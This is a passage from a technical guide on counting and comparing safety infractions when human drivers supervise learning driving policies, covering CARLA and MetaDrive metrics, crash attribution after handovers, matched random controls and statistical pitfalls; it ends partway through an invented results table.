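The best direct comparison using human supervisors comes from the ThriftyDAgger study, in which Hoque and colleagues asked ten participants to supervise three simulated robots at once, each doing the ring task. With the automatic triggers, participants played a card-matching game until a robot signaled for help. With HG-DAgger, they watched all three robots instead of playing.

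| Method | Tasks completed | Interventions | Human actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HG-DAgger | 5.1 | 10.6 | 198 |
| SafeDAgger | 3.0 | 22.1 | 234 |
| LazyDAgger | 5.1 | 10.0 | 220 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 9.2 | 7.9 | 179 |

Participants also reported less frustration and mental effort with LazyDAgger and ThriftyDAgger than with the other two methods. Compared with humans who watched the robots and decided when to take over, SafeDAgger did worse, LazyDAgger did about the same, and ThriftyDAgger did better. An automatic trigger therefore doesn't guarantee an improvement, but a good one can beat a person whose attention is divided between three robots.

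The result does not transfer easily to a single car. Robots waiting for help in this study stood idle and came to no harm. Each session also lasted only 350 time steps, probably too short to reveal much about fatigue. A safety driver has to watch a single dangerous vehicle anyway, so an automatic trigger saves little of their time. The driver can also recognise hazards missing from the training data, such as a child about to run after a ball.

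A developer could let either the person or the trigger start a handover. *HG-DAgger* mentions an older method that does this, Confidence-Based Autonomy, and objects that handovers started by the robot disturb the human driver. With a strict return rule and few false alarms, that disturbance may be worth accepting. If the driver misses 10% of dangerous situations and the trigger misses 20%, together they would miss 2% if their misses were independent. The true figure is probably higher, because both can miss a car that cuts in without warning, and because a driver who relies on the trigger may watch the road less closely.

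## Counting infractions while data are gathered

Whoever or whatever decides the handovers, a developer needs a record of what goes wrong while the learner drives. Five choices shape that record:

1. List the events that count as infractions.
2. Say when one event ends and the next begins.
3. Grade the events by severity.
4. Decide how to record who had control.
5. Choose the denominator, such as kilometres driven or minutes of the expert's time.

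Each choice can change which method looks safer, so the developer should make all five before collection starts. A developer who makes them afterwards can often find a combination that favours the method they prefer.

### Which events count

Driving simulators come with ready-made lists of infractions. The CARLA simulator has a public leaderboard for driving software, and its *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* gives each type of infraction a coefficient for its severity.

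| Infraction | Coefficient |
| --- | --- |
| Collision with a pedestrian | 1.0 |
| Collision with another vehicle | 0.70 |
| Collision with a static object | 0.60 |
| Running a red light | 0.40 |
| Failing to yield to an emergency vehicle | 0.40 |
| Staying blocked in a scenario for 4 minutes | 0.40 |
| Driving much more slowly than nearby traffic | up to 0.40 |
| Running a stop sign | 0.25 |

Driving off the road has no fixed coefficient. Instead, the car gets no credit for that part of the route.

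Some of these infractions are not safety failures. A learner that waits too long at a junction gets the same coefficient as one that runs a red light, so a safety count should leave out timeouts and slow driving or list them separately.

CARLA also ends a run if the car strays more than 30 metres from its route or does nothing for 180 seconds. The criteria list these "shutdown events" separately from infractions, but the example log on the same page includes a route deviation in its total of two infractions. A developer who uses the log's total will therefore get a different count from one who follows the criteria.

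The list in MetaDrive's *Reward, Cost, Termination, and Step Information* is much shorter. At each time step, the default cost is 1 if the car is off the road or hitting a vehicle or an object, and 0 otherwise. The settings include a cost for hitting a person, but the default cost function in the documentation never uses it, so developers have to add that check themselves. The function doesn't check for traffic lights either, so a learner that runs ten red lights without hitting anything would have ten infractions under CARLA's rules and none under MetaDrive's.

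### When an event begins and ends

A cost that accumulates at every time step can differ greatly from a count of events. If a car scrapes along a barrier for two seconds at ten steps a second, its cost is 20. A car that hits two parked vehicles for one step each has a cost of 2, although it has had twice as many collisions.

The rule for ending a run also affects the infraction count. MetaDrive normally ends a run at the first crash, but its environment for safety research lets the car continue after hitting a vehicle or an object, so the cost can keep rising.

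The same ambiguity affects published results. *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (Peng, Mo and colleagues, 2025) defines "total safety cost" as the number of crashes during training, but in its appendix the cost increases by 1 for each time step in collision. The two definitions agree only if every collision lasts a single step.

One workable rule is that a collision starts at first contact and ends once the car has been clear of the object for two seconds. Contact with a different object starts a new collision immediately. The developer can record each collision's duration separately, so that a long scrape still looks worse than a brief touch.

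### Grading severity

CARLA combines the coefficients into one penalty, which multiplies the percentage of the route completed:

penalty = 1 / (1 + sum of coefficient × number of infractions of that type)

A car that hits one pedestrian scores 1 / (1 + 1.0) = 0.5, and a car that runs four stop signs scores 1 / (1 + 4 × 0.25) = 0.5, so the combined score cannot show whether the car hit anyone.

The score also depends on the version of the rules. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* multiplied the score by 0.70 for each red light run, so running ten left 0.70¹⁰ ≈ 0.03. The current formula gives 1 / (1 + 10 × 0.40) = 0.20, about seven times as much for the same driving. For a single red light, the two versions give nearly the same score, 0.70 and 0.71.

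Any set of weights involves judgement. In 2021, a team at ORNL, a US national laboratory, developed a driving score for CARLA and adjusted it until it consistently agreed with human evaluators. A score tuned this way reflects people's opinions of the driving, which may differ from the harm the driving would cause. CARLA's coefficients also ignore speed, so hitting a parked car at 5 km/h counts as much as hitting it at 80 km/h.

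The safest practice is to publish the raw count for each type of event, with impact speeds, and to treat any weighted score as an extra. Reward figures, such as the 5% loss under DART, are even less useful than weighted scores.

### Who had control

Software can log who had control at every time step, but that record is not enough to determine who caused a crash. If a learner drives at 50 km/h towards a stopped lorry and the trigger fires one second before impact, the log will show that the expert was driving when the car crashed. But an expert who needs 3.5 seconds to react and brake, as in the earlier example, would have had almost no chance of preventing it.

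Blaming the expert for such crashes would make late triggers look better than they are, because crashes the learner caused would be counted as the expert's. A developer can avoid this by putting every crash within a fixed time after a handover into a separate category. Wasif, Moore and colleagues (2026) used a similar rule for simulated cyberattacks in *Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Framework with Adaptive Intrusion Response for Autonomous Vehicles*, attributing a collision or road departure to an attack if it happened within 3 seconds of the attack's end. For handovers, the window should be at least as long as the expert needs to react and complete a manoeuvre. Crashes just after the learner gets control back need a window too, because the expert may have returned a car that was already drifting.

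A simulator allows a more direct test. The developer can restore the state at handover and have the expert drive from there 20 times. If the expert crashes in 19 of those runs, the crash was nearly certain before the handover, but if the expert crashes in only one, the original crash was probably the expert's mistake.

Peng and colleagues separate the two causes in a bound on how often the person and learner together take an undesired action:

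chance of an undesired action per step ≤ κ + ε × ψ

Here κ is the chance that the learner acts badly and the person fails to intervene, ε is the chance that the person acts badly when in control, and ψ is the share of steps on which the person has control. With κ = 0.002, ε = 0.001 and ψ = 0.4, the bound is 0.0024, of which missed interventions contribute 0.002. An earlier trigger might reduce missed interventions. If ε were large, the person would need more practice or easier handovers.

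The proof takes ε from situations that arise when the person drives. After a takeover, the person starts from a situation the learner created, where mistakes are probably more common, so the true risk may exceed the bound.

Attributing each infraction to the expert or the learner helps a developer decide what to fix. The total number of infractions matters more when comparing how safe two methods are during collection, because a collision harms a pedestrian just as much whoever was in control.

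### Takeovers, stops and faults

The learner can lose control for several reasons, and the log should keep them apart:

- **Learner abort:** the learner's own software gives up, for example because it finds no clear path.
- **Safety-system stop:** a separate system, such as automatic emergency braking, overrides the learner.
- **Human takeover:** a person takes control, with or without a request from the software.
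- **Equipment fault:** a camera fails or a connection drops.

None of these is an infraction unless the car also breaks one of the listed rules. CARLA's shutdown events include several of them. A car that does nothing for 180 seconds probably has a poor policy, while 60 seconds without communication between the programs is more likely to result from a technical fault. If a fault leads to a crash, the developer should report the crash separately rather than delete it.

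Safety systems can hide a learner's mistakes. Wasif and colleagues' method, RAIL (unrelated to Judah and colleagues' algorithm of the same name), computes a risk score and, when the score is high, blends the learner's action with a correction such as braking or a speed limit. Its infraction count therefore reflects the combined performance of the learner, the safety system and the human supervisor.

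Counting takeovers as infractions is easy but can be misleading. If a cautious driver takes over 30 times and has no collisions, while a relaxed driver supervising the same learner takes over 5 times and has 2 collisions, counting takeovers would make the cautious driver's sessions look six times as dangerous. People also take over for reasons other than danger. For example, Peng and colleagues encouraged participants to intervene whenever the learner drove in a way the participants would not.

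Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Learning to Mastery*, trained a real vehicle on the campus roads of Tianjin University for 100,000 steps, at ten steps a second. They reported how often the human driver took over but gave no count of infractions. The takeover rate fell at first, then rose temporarily at around 50,000 steps, when the vehicle began to meet more pedestrians, cyclists and other vehicles. By 80,000 steps, the vehicle could complete the route without help. The temporary rise may mean that the learner was driving dangerously or that the human driver was sensibly careful around pedestrians, and we can't tell which from the takeover rate alone.

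### Choosing the denominator

A total count of infractions favours the method that drove least, so a comparison usually needs a rate. But the choice of rate can reverse the ranking, as in this invented example.

| | Method A | Method B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Infractions | 12 | 8 |
| Distance | 100 km | 40 km |
| Expert's time | 20 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Infractions per km | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Infractions per expert minute | 0.6 | 0.4 |

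Method A is safer than Method B per kilometre but less safe per minute of the expert's time, because its learner drives much further for each minute of help and so has more opportunities to crash.

Infractions per kilometre are useful for judging the danger to other people on a given stretch of road. Infractions per expert minute are useful when the expert's time is the limit. If the developer can pay for only 20 minutes, Method A will cause 12 infractions and Method B 8.

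A developer often cares most about a third figure, the total number of infractions before the policy is good enough to use. If Method A reaches the required standard after 100 km and Method B after 80 km, then at the same rates Method A causes 12 infractions and Method B causes 16. To measure this, the developer must define "good enough" in advance and keep collecting data until both methods meet that standard.

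Infractions per hour can be misleading because a learner can lower its rate by moving very slowly or stopping. A percentage, such as the 13.83% infraction rate reported for UAIL, means little unless the reader knows what it is a percentage of.

### Reported crashes during training

Peng and colleagues compared several ways of learning from human takeovers in MetaDrive, with real people using a keyboard. Their method, proxy value propagation (PVP), trains a network to assign a value of +1 to the person's actions and −1 to the learner's actions that the person overrode. It then spreads these values to other steps, and the learner prefers actions with high values. AIM's trigger uses similar labels with the signs reversed.

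PVP uses reinforcement learning methods, which train a learner to choose actions with high long-term value, but it receives no reward from the simulator. HACO also combines human takeovers with reinforcement learning. HG-DAgger and IWR (Intervention Weighted Regression, which gives extra weight to data from interventions) are imitation methods. TD3 is an ordinary reinforcement learning method that involves no human.

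| Method | Total steps | Steps under human control | Total safety cost | Cost per 1,000 steps | Success rate of final policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Behaviour cloning | 30,000 | 30,000 | 39 | 1.30 | 0.07 |
| HG-DAgger | 51,000 | 39,000 | 56 | 1.10 | 0.05 |
| IWR | 45,000 | 35,800 | 52 | 1.16 | 0.47 |
| HACO | 40,000 | 19,200 | 130 | 3.25 | 0.14 |
| PVP | 40,000 | 14,600 | 76.8 | 1.92 | 0.86 |
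| TD3 | 1,000,000 | none | 1,740 | 1.74 | 0.70 |

The behaviour-cloning row shows that even plain human demonstrations involved 39 infractions. PVP produced by far the best policy, but it had more infractions during training than HG-DAgger or IWR, both in total and per step.

Peng and colleagues emphasise that the methods with human takeovers had far fewer total infractions during training than ordinary reinforcement learning. However, TD3 drove 25 times as many steps as PVP and had slightly fewer infractions per step. The total still matters more to someone training on a real road, because PVP reached a better policy after 40,000 steps than TD3 did after a million.

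It would also help to have a log of who was in control at each crash, because the ranking of the two learners depends on it. If the learner was in control at every crash, HG-DAgger's learner crashed 4.7 times per 1,000 steps of its own driving, compared with 3.0 for PVP's. If people instead crashed as often after takeovers as they did in the plain demonstrations, human driving would account for about 51 of HG-DAgger's 56 crashes and 19 of PVP's 77, and the learners' rates would be about 0.4 and 2.3 per 1,000 steps.

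Wasif and colleagues reported training violations, meaning collisions and other safety events, for a similar set of methods.

| Method | Uses reinforcement learning? | Total steps | Training violations | Violations per 1,000 steps | Success rate of final policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wasif and colleagues' method | Yes | 30,000 | 29.07 | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| HAIM-DRL | Yes | 30,000 | 29.84 | 0.99 | 0.85 |
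| HACO | Yes | 30,000 | 30.05 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| HG-DAgger | No | 50,000 | 35.58 | 0.71 | 0.04 |
| IWR | No | 50,000 | 69.74 | 1.39 | 0.61 |

The top three methods differed by less than one violation, while the standard deviation across training runs was 10 to 11 for each, so the results are no evidence that any of them is safer than the others. HG-DAgger had the lowest violation rate per step, but its final policy almost never succeeded.

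The definitions are also hard to reconcile. Wasif and colleagues say that a run ends when the car collides or leaves the road, yet one of their baselines averaged 4.12 violations per test run. Either most of these were lane departures that did not end the run, or the software counted each time step spent in violation.

Counts from different papers are not comparable. HACO had a cost of 130 in one study and about 30 violations in the other. PVP's cost was 76.8 in its own paper but 33.67 in a simulated test by Li and colleagues, despite 10,000 more steps. Li and colleagues used 20 training scenarios instead of 50 and a steering wheel instead of a keyboard, and they did not count collisions with pavements as a cost. Any of these differences could have affected the counts, as could the supervisors' skill.

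These figures do not show whether uncertainty-triggered collection is safer, because a person decides when to intervene in all the takeover methods. The takeover methods that use reinforcement learning also train on the learner's own driving, so their better final policies may have little to do with which expert data they gathered.

### Near misses

Collisions may be too rare to distinguish two methods, so a developer can also count near misses. One common measure is time to collision, the distance to an object divided by the speed at which the car is approaching it. Wasif and colleagues turn it into a score between 0 and 1:

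score = exp(−time to collision / τ)

where τ sets how quickly the score falls as the available time grows. With τ = 2 seconds, an object 20 metres ahead and a closing speed of 5 metres per second, the time to collision is 4 seconds and the score is about 0.14. At 5 metres, the time is 1 second and the score is about 0.61.

When the time-to-collision score was removed from the system, the final policy's success rate fell from 0.85 to 0.67, and violations rose from 0.75 to 1.02 per run. This suggests that time to collision carries useful information about danger, although the test measured its value for control, not for counting near misses.

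A developer could count one near miss for each encounter with another road user in which the time to collision falls below a preset limit, such as 1.5 seconds. Counting every time step below the limit would repeat the problem with long scrapes. Time to collision assumes constant speeds, and it does not detect a car drifting towards the edge of an empty road. The distance to the edge is more useful in that case. Neither CARLA's list of infractions nor MetaDrive's cost includes near misses, so the developer has to calculate them from recorded positions and speeds.

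Near misses are a good substitute for collisions only if the two tend to rise and fall together. A developer can check this in a simulator by comparing the two rates across several policies that crash often enough for both to be measured. The check is especially important if the trigger uses time to collision, since it may reduce near misses with a short time to collision without preventing other kinds of crashes.

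### What zero collisions can show

If a car drives 100 km without a collision, its true collision rate may still be well above zero. Assume that collisions happen independently at a constant rate of r per kilometre. The chance of seeing none in 100 km is then e^(−100r). Setting this to 5% gives

r = ln(20) / 100 ≈ 0.03 per km

If a car drives 100 km without a collision, its true collision rate could still be as high as about 3 per 100 km, at 95% confidence. With zero collisions, the upper limit is about 3 divided by the distance driven, so the car would have to drive about 3,000 km without a collision to show that its rate is below 1 per 1,000 km. A single collision in 100 km raises the upper limit to about 4.7 per 100 km.

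The same rule applies to final policies. HG-DAgger's policy had no collisions in its test on a real car, but it drove only about a kilometre, so the result is consistent with a rate of up to about 3 collisions per kilometre.

The constant-rate assumption is doubtful during collection because the developer keeps retraining the learner. The limit then describes, at best, the average risk over those 100 km, and it may not hold for the next version of the learner or for a busier road. Clustered data, such as repeated drives on the same route, can make the limit understate the risk.

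### What simulation leaves out

People who supervise a simulated car behave differently from people who could be hurt. The five participants in Peng and colleagues' study were college students watching a screen, in sessions of at most an hour followed by at least three hours' rest. Drivers in a real car might take over earlier out of fear, causing more takeovers and fewer crashes, or they might get tired during a full day's work and miss more of the learner's mistakes.

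Simulated traffic is also more predictable than real traffic. In Wasif and colleagues' tests, the other cars followed standard formulas for keeping their distance and changing lanes. Real drivers may brake in alarm or give an erratic car more room, so its mistakes could cause more or fewer crashes on real roads than in simulation.

When a program acts as the expert, the experiment leaves out human reaction time and mistakes such as pressing the wrong pedal or losing track of who is driving. Recording no crashes after handovers to a program does not show that handovers to a person would be safe.

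Counts from real vehicles have a different weakness. A simulator can register every contact, but a light scrape on a real car may go unnoticed unless the developer checks the bodywork and the recordings after each session.

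## Designing and reporting a fair comparison

Infraction counts can show that one collection method is safer than another only if both methods had a fair chance to do well. The protocol below is for an experiment in which human drivers teach a car in a simulator or on a closed track. The driving results are invented to keep the arithmetic simple, except those credited to a named study.

### State the claim first

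An active method could be better in three ways. Each needs its own primary measure, the one result used to judge whether the method is better in that way.

| Claim | Primary measure | Result that would support it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Collection is safer | Infractions while gathering data | Clearly fewer than in the control |
| The finished policy is safer | Infractions by the policy alone on new routes | Clearly fewer than in the control |
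| The same safety takes less expert effort | Expert minutes needed to reach a preset standard | Fewer minutes, with infractions no more than a preset margin above the control's |

The experimenter should write down the claim, the measure and its denominator before collection starts. If three independent measures each have a 5% risk of a false positive, the risk of at least one false positive is 14%. An experimenter who picks the claim after collection takes that larger risk without reporting it.

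A trigger's saving in labels should also be measured against the same number of randomly timed labels, not against labelling everything. In *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring*, McEwen, Zhang and Stowell (2026) reviewed 164 studies on wildlife recordings and camera traps. They warn that a saving of more than 99% of labels may only mean that the archive was full of near-duplicates and that a small random sample would have done as well. Two hours of motorway driving also contain thousands of nearly identical frames.

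### Specify five arms

An arm is the set of sessions that use one collection method. A full comparison has five.

1. **Plain demonstrations**, with written instructions about what to cover.
2. **Tuned noise**, at a level the experimenter chose on separate practice routes.
3. **Random switching**, with odds fixed in advance.
4. **Uncertainty trigger**, with a threshold chosen on the same practice routes.
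5. **Matched random control**, in which the expert takes over as often and for as long as under the trigger, but at random times.

The written instructions matter because some people plan demonstrations much better than others. In *GUILD*, Dass, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) asked eight roboticists to divide a fixed number of demonstrations among tasks of their choice. The resulting policies varied in quality, and on average they did about as well as policies trained on demonstrations spread evenly across tasks suggested by a vision-language model, a network that processes both images and text.

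The matched random control takes the most work to set up:

1. Record how many takeovers the trigger causes in each round and how long each one lasts.
2. In the same round of the control, shuffle those lengths and start the takeovers at random moments.
3. Give the driver the same warning sound and the same time to take the wheel.
4. Train the same networks and compute the same uncertainty score, but ignore it.

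The match has to hold in every round because a trigger may fire often at first and rarely later. In *Learning on a Budget via Teacher Imitation*, a 2021 study of reinforcement learning, for example, learners could ask for advice on 25,000 of 5 million steps. The random arm asked with a probability of 0.5, which would use up the budget in about the first 50,000 steps, or 1% of training. A learner that asks when it is uncertain can save some requests for later, so comparing the two partly measures the benefit of asking late.

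The control needs a list of takeovers from a trigger session, so if it used each driver's own list, every driver would have to do the control second. The experimenter can instead use another driver's list, with a pilot session to supply the first one. A takeover of fixed length may also end in the middle of a bend. The expert should then keep control until the car is stable, and the software should subtract the extra seconds from later takeovers.

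In the control, the learner also has to drive through moments when the trigger would have called for help, so on a real track a safety driver will sometimes have to step in. If those recordings join the training data, the control becomes partly a method in which a person decides when to take over. Running this arm in a simulator is better, or at least keeping the safety driver's recordings out of the training data and reporting how many there were.

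Each pair of arms answers a different question.

| Comparison | Effect it isolates |
| --- | --- |
| Noise and plain demonstrations | Recoveries close to the expert's path |
| Random switching and plain demonstrations | Situations the learner creates, together with any trouble from sharing control |
| Matched control and random switching | The expert's share of control and the length of each turn |
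| Trigger and matched control | The timing of takeovers |
| Trigger and noise | No single effect, but the practical choice between an active method and a cheap passive one |

A trigger can outperform plain demonstrations even if its uncertainty score is worthless, because the data it collects include the learner's own mistakes. Only the comparison with the matched control tests the score. Random timing can also be hard to beat. McEwen and colleagues call the lack of a random baseline a critical flaw, and one study in their review found that uncertainty sampling did worse than random selection over much of training.

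### Studies that used a random control

*Fleet-DAgger* (2022) comes close to the matched design. In its simulations, 10 trained policies stood in for human supervisors and helped 100 robots. The study's method, C.U.R., assigned supervisors based on whether each robot had already broken a constraint, how uncertain it was and how likely it was to break one. *Fleet-DAgger* tuned a random assignment rule to use the same amount of supervisor time on average, and both rules had the same minimum takeover length. Another arm, trained only on recorded demonstrations, got enough extra demonstrations to match that supervisor time.

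C.U.R. completed more tasks than the random rule in all three simulations. It also caused fewer constraint violations (falls) with two walking robots, but more (dropped cubes) with a robot hand. The suggested explanation for the extra drops is that C.U.R. reset failed robots promptly, which gave them more chances to fail again.

This is good evidence that it matters where supervisors spend their time, but it does not isolate the effect of uncertainty. The random rule matched C.U.R. on total supervisor time, but not on the number and length of takeovers. Unlike the random rule, C.U.R. also gave priority to failed robots and used a risk estimate.

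*Vision-based Navigation with Language-based Assistance via Imitation Learning with Indirect Intervention* (2018) matched the number of requests more directly. One arm asked for help at randomly chosen steps, up to a fixed budget, and another used the same budget at the start of each task. But each agent kept its training rule for requesting help in the final test, so the results reflect both the value of the training data and the value of help during the test.

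A third study, *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023), did not match the amount of expert help between its two conditions. It ran HG-DAgger with a simulated expert that took over when its action differed from the learner's by more than a threshold, and again with an expert that took over at random. On a scale where 100 is a reference expert's score, training with the threshold-based expert scored higher than training with the random one when a robot hand turned a pen (54 against 38), lower on Walker (37 against 67) and about the same on Hopper (49 against 51). The random expert intervened with a probability of 85% at every step, regardless of how often the threshold-based expert did, so the amount of expert data may explain the differences as well as the timing does.

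### Hold one budget equal and report the others

An experimenter can try to equalise labels, demonstrations, expert minutes, total driving or training computation. These conflict whenever the expert has a different share of control in two arms, because

total driving time = expert's driving time / expert's share of control

At ten labelled frames a second, an expert produces 12,000 labels in 20 minutes at the wheel. Collecting them takes 20 minutes of driving with plain demonstrations, but 80 minutes if a trigger gives the expert control 25% of the time. If the experimenter instead limits both arms to 20 minutes of driving, the trigger arm gets only 5 expert minutes and 3,000 labels.

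| Budget the arms share | Methods it favours |
| --- | --- |
| Labels | Triggers, because the learner's own driving costs nothing |
| Demonstrations | Methods with long demonstrations, which contain more labels |
| Expert minutes at the wheel | Triggers, because time spent watching or waiting costs nothing |
| Expert minutes including watching | Plain demonstrations and noise, because every minute produces labels |
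| Total driving | Plain demonstrations and noise, for the same reason |
| Training computation | Methods that train one network once, instead of an ensemble after every round |

Published comparisons control different quantities. *RECALL* (Karli and Fitzgerald, 2026) matched the tasks and the number of demonstrations. Its passive demonstrations began at the start of a task and its active ones at a moment of uncertainty within it, so the same number of demonstrations may not provide the same number of labels. The AIM experiment capped the expert's involvement and let total driving vary almost fivefold.

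A comparison is most useful when every method gets the same amount of the resource that will be scarce in use. For a company with one instructor, that resource is the instructor's working time, including time spent watching. It also helps to test policies at several budgets, as Dass and colleagues did, because the ranking of methods may change between 5 and 50 minutes.

The comparison between the trigger and the matched control is the exception. The expert has the same share of control in both, so every budget in the table can be equal at once.

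Training computation is easiest to equalise after collection, by training a new policy from scratch on each arm's data with the same network and number of training steps. Similarly, Cai and colleagues trained new policies on the expert data that AIM had requested. These succeeded about as often as policies trained on data from PVP, where the expert watched throughout.

The labeling budget should also include the labels used to evaluate the policy, which have to come from separate, randomly chosen driving. Suppose one frame in ten is hard, and a learner makes mistakes on 30% of hard frames and 2% of easy ones. Its true error rate is 4.8%, but if it is tested on frames selected by a trigger, and 80% of those are hard, its measured error rate is 24.4%. McEwen and colleagues point out that most studies of active learning in their field leave evaluation labels out of the budget.

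### Make the sessions comparable

Every driver should begin each arm with a fresh copy of the same starting policy. Otherwise the arm run second benefits from data collected in the first.

The starting positions, weather and traffic should match as well. *Training Controllable World Models via Action Influence Maximization* (2026) gives a reason from a related field, in which networks learn to predict the effects of actions. Most of the advantage of collecting data with random actions came from varied starting states, and the method did much worse when every run started from the same state.

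The experimenter needs three sets of routes: one for collecting data, one for tuning thresholds and noise levels, and one for final testing. All arms should get the same amount of tuning. In a simulator, they should also share random seeds, the numbers that determine which cars appear and when.

Dass and colleagues saved effort in part of their real-robot work by recording 49 tasks once and having every method select from the same archive. This is a fair way to compare methods that select recordings, but it does not work for takeovers, because a takeover changes what happens next.

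Drivers improve with practice. If practice reduces infractions by 3 percentage points and everyone uses the trigger last, those 3 points will look like an effect of the trigger. With two arms, half the drivers should start with each. With five, each arm should appear in each position equally often, which takes a multiple of five drivers. Testing the arms on separate days helps prevent tiredness from carrying over.

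Drivers will know when they are giving a plain demonstration, but they need not know whether a takeover was prompted by the trigger or the matched control. If they knew, they might rely on the trigger more than on the control. Whoever counts infractions from the video should not know which arm it shows either. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of research on robot hands, recommends similar precautions for testing finished policies. The experimenter writes the success criteria beforehand, someone else scores the runs, and the policies take turns within one session in an order that hides which is which. Because they take turns, changes in lighting or worn parts affect all the policies alike.

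Safety stopping rules should be the same in every arm. For example, the experimenter might end a session after two collisions above 20 km/h and suspend the whole study after any contact with a person. The results must include stopped sessions and the distance driven in each, so that readers can calculate those sessions' infraction rates.

Stopping a comparison when the results look convincing makes a false positive more likely. If two methods are equally safe and the experimenter checks for significance at the 5% level after each of ten equal batches, the chance of a false positive rises from 5% to about 19%. Sequential tests correct for repeated checks and can save many trials. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* cites a case in which 18 trials were enough to establish a difference using graded scores for partial progress, while scoring only success or failure would have required 80.

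### Count drivers, not frames

Suppose 12 drivers collect data with a trigger and 12 others with the matched control. Each driver contributes 1,800 frames, so each arm has 21,600. The car is committing an infraction in 14% of frames with the trigger and 20% with the control.

If all the frames were independent, the difference of 6 points would have a standard error of about 0.4 points, and chance could be ruled out. But frames from one driver resemble each other. A cautious driver has few infractions all session, and a single long scrape fills dozens of frames. The usual correction is

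effective number of frames = total frames / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where m is the number of frames per driver and ρ is the correlation between two frames from the same driver. Even with a correlation of only 0.05, the divisor is 1 + 1,799 × 0.05 ≈ 91, and the 21,600 frames are worth about 240 independent ones. The standard error rises to 3.4 points, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −1 to 13 points. The trigger may well be safer, but these results no longer establish it.

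Longer sessions would hardly help. With 3,600 frames per driver, the effective number rises only from 238 to 239, because it can never exceed 12 / 0.05 = 240. Doubling the number of drivers instead would double it to 475.

*HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026) makes the same point about factory robots that do one job after another without a reset. Each job depends on the state left by earlier jobs, so the whole run is the unit to count. It adds that standard corrections for clustered data can be unreliable with few runs, and that sequential tests must also allow for the clustering. With 12 drivers, a simple and safe approach is to calculate one infraction rate per driver and analyse those 12 numbers.

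### Pair the results by driver

Researchers can recover much of the lost precision by having the same 12 drivers use both methods. They can then compare each driver's results between the two methods, so differences between cautious and careless drivers largely cancel out.

In the example, drivers' infraction rates have a standard deviation of about 8 points with the trigger and 9 with the control. If the two rates have a correlation of 0.7 across drivers, the standard error of the average change is 1.9 points, and the 95% interval runs from about 2 to 10 points. The difference is still 6 points, but the interval now excludes zero with half as many people.

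Pairing helps only if drivers are consistent. If the correlation between drivers' two rates were below about 0.4, the interval would still include zero. The correlation could be that low if frames resemble each other because of single events, such as the long scrape, rather than because of how each person drives.

Final policies can be compared on paired scenarios, where both start from the same place in the same traffic. The analysis counts the scenarios where only one policy succeeds. According to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, 57 paired scenarios are enough to detect a 20-point difference in success at conventional power, if outcomes differ in 30% of them. Estimating a single success rate to within 10 points takes about 100 trials, and measuring the rate of rare infractions such as collisions takes far more.

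### Choose the checkpoint before the final test

Training software usually saves several versions of a policy, called checkpoints. Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true success rate of 60%, and the experimenter tests each in 500 independent trials. Each measured rate has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 500) ≈ 2.2 points. The highest of ten such rates is on average 1.54 standard errors above the true rate, so the checkpoint that scores highest will appear to succeed about 63.4% of the time.

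With 50 trials per checkpoint, the bias is nearly 11 points. Averaging the best results from several training runs does not remove it, because each is too high by a similar amount. The bias can also favour one method. If a method that retrains often has 40 checkpoints, its best result will be 4.7 points too high, which gives it a lead of more than a point over an identical method with ten.

Researchers can avoid this bias by choosing a checkpoint with one set of results and reporting a separate set. *Beyond Reconstruction* (2026) chose the checkpoint that best predicted held-out expert actions, then measured success in separate trials. This method can still pick a poor policy, because accuracy on the expert's situations does not measure covariate shift. In *Critical Interval MSE* (2026), choosing by ordinary prediction error gave a policy that scored 42.5 points below the best one available.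 Choosing by an error measure that concentrates on critical parts of the task gave the best one.

For driving, the experimenter can test the same number of checkpoints from each arm on the tuning routes, then test each arm's best checkpoint on the final routes. Always using the last checkpoint is also fair if the experimenter decides to do so in advance.

### Repeat the collection as well as the training

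Two training runs on the same data can produce policies of different quality, because the network's initial weights and the order of the examples are random. Two rounds of collection differ even more, since a small change in the learner can lead to different mistakes and different takeovers. Dass and colleagues repeated both collection and training in simulation. For each method and task, they collected data three times, trained five policies at each evaluation and tested every policy 100 times. They calculated the uncertainty across the three collections rather than treating the 1,500 trials as independent.

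For c collections, k training runs on each and n trials per policy,

standard error² = C² / c + R² / (c × k) + S² / (c × k × n)

where C is the standard deviation between collections, R is the standard deviation between training runs on the same data, and S is the standard deviation of a single trial. S is about 49 points for a success rate of 60%. Suppose C is 6 points and R is 4. Three collections with five training runs each then give a standard error of 3.8 points. Treating all 1,500 trials as independent would give 1.3. Fifteen collections with one training run each need no more training or testing, and they reduce the standard error to 2.3, but they take five times as much of the expert's time.

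Three collections are also too few for a useful confidence interval. The multiplier for a 95% interval is 4.3 with three results, compared with about 2 for large samples, so a standard error of 3.8 points gives an interval of plus or minus 16 points. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* recommends reporting results from three seeds as a range and stating that it is not a confidence interval.

### "Not significant" does not mean "equal"

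A nonsignificant result may mean that the methods are equal or that there is too little data. In the example with 24 drivers, the interval included zero but also a 13-point advantage for the trigger, so it would be wrong to conclude that the two methods were equally safe. Researchers often treat nonsignificant differences as evidence of equality, as Karli and Fitzgerald do with a 4-point difference in success (p = 0.17).

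To claim the same safety for less effort, the experimenter must decide in advance how much worse still counts as "the same". Suppose the margin is 2 extra percentage points of infractions. If the trigger's infraction rate is 0.5 points higher, with a confidence interval from −3 to 4, the difference is not significant, but the claim is unsupported because the true difference could exceed 2 points. If the rate is 1 point higher, with an interval from 0.2 to 1.8, the trigger is significantly worse, but the claim is supported because the whole interval lies below the margin.

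### A model results table

In this invented experiment, ten drivers each used all five methods in a simulator, spending 20 minutes at the wheel with each. For each method, the experimenter trained three policies on each driver's data and tested each policy for 50 km, a total of 1,500 km per method. The claim, stated in advance, was that the trigger's timing makes collection safer.

| | Plain | Noise | Random switching | Matched control | Trigger |
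| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expert minutes at the wheel, per driver | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Total driving minutes, per driver | 20 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 80 |
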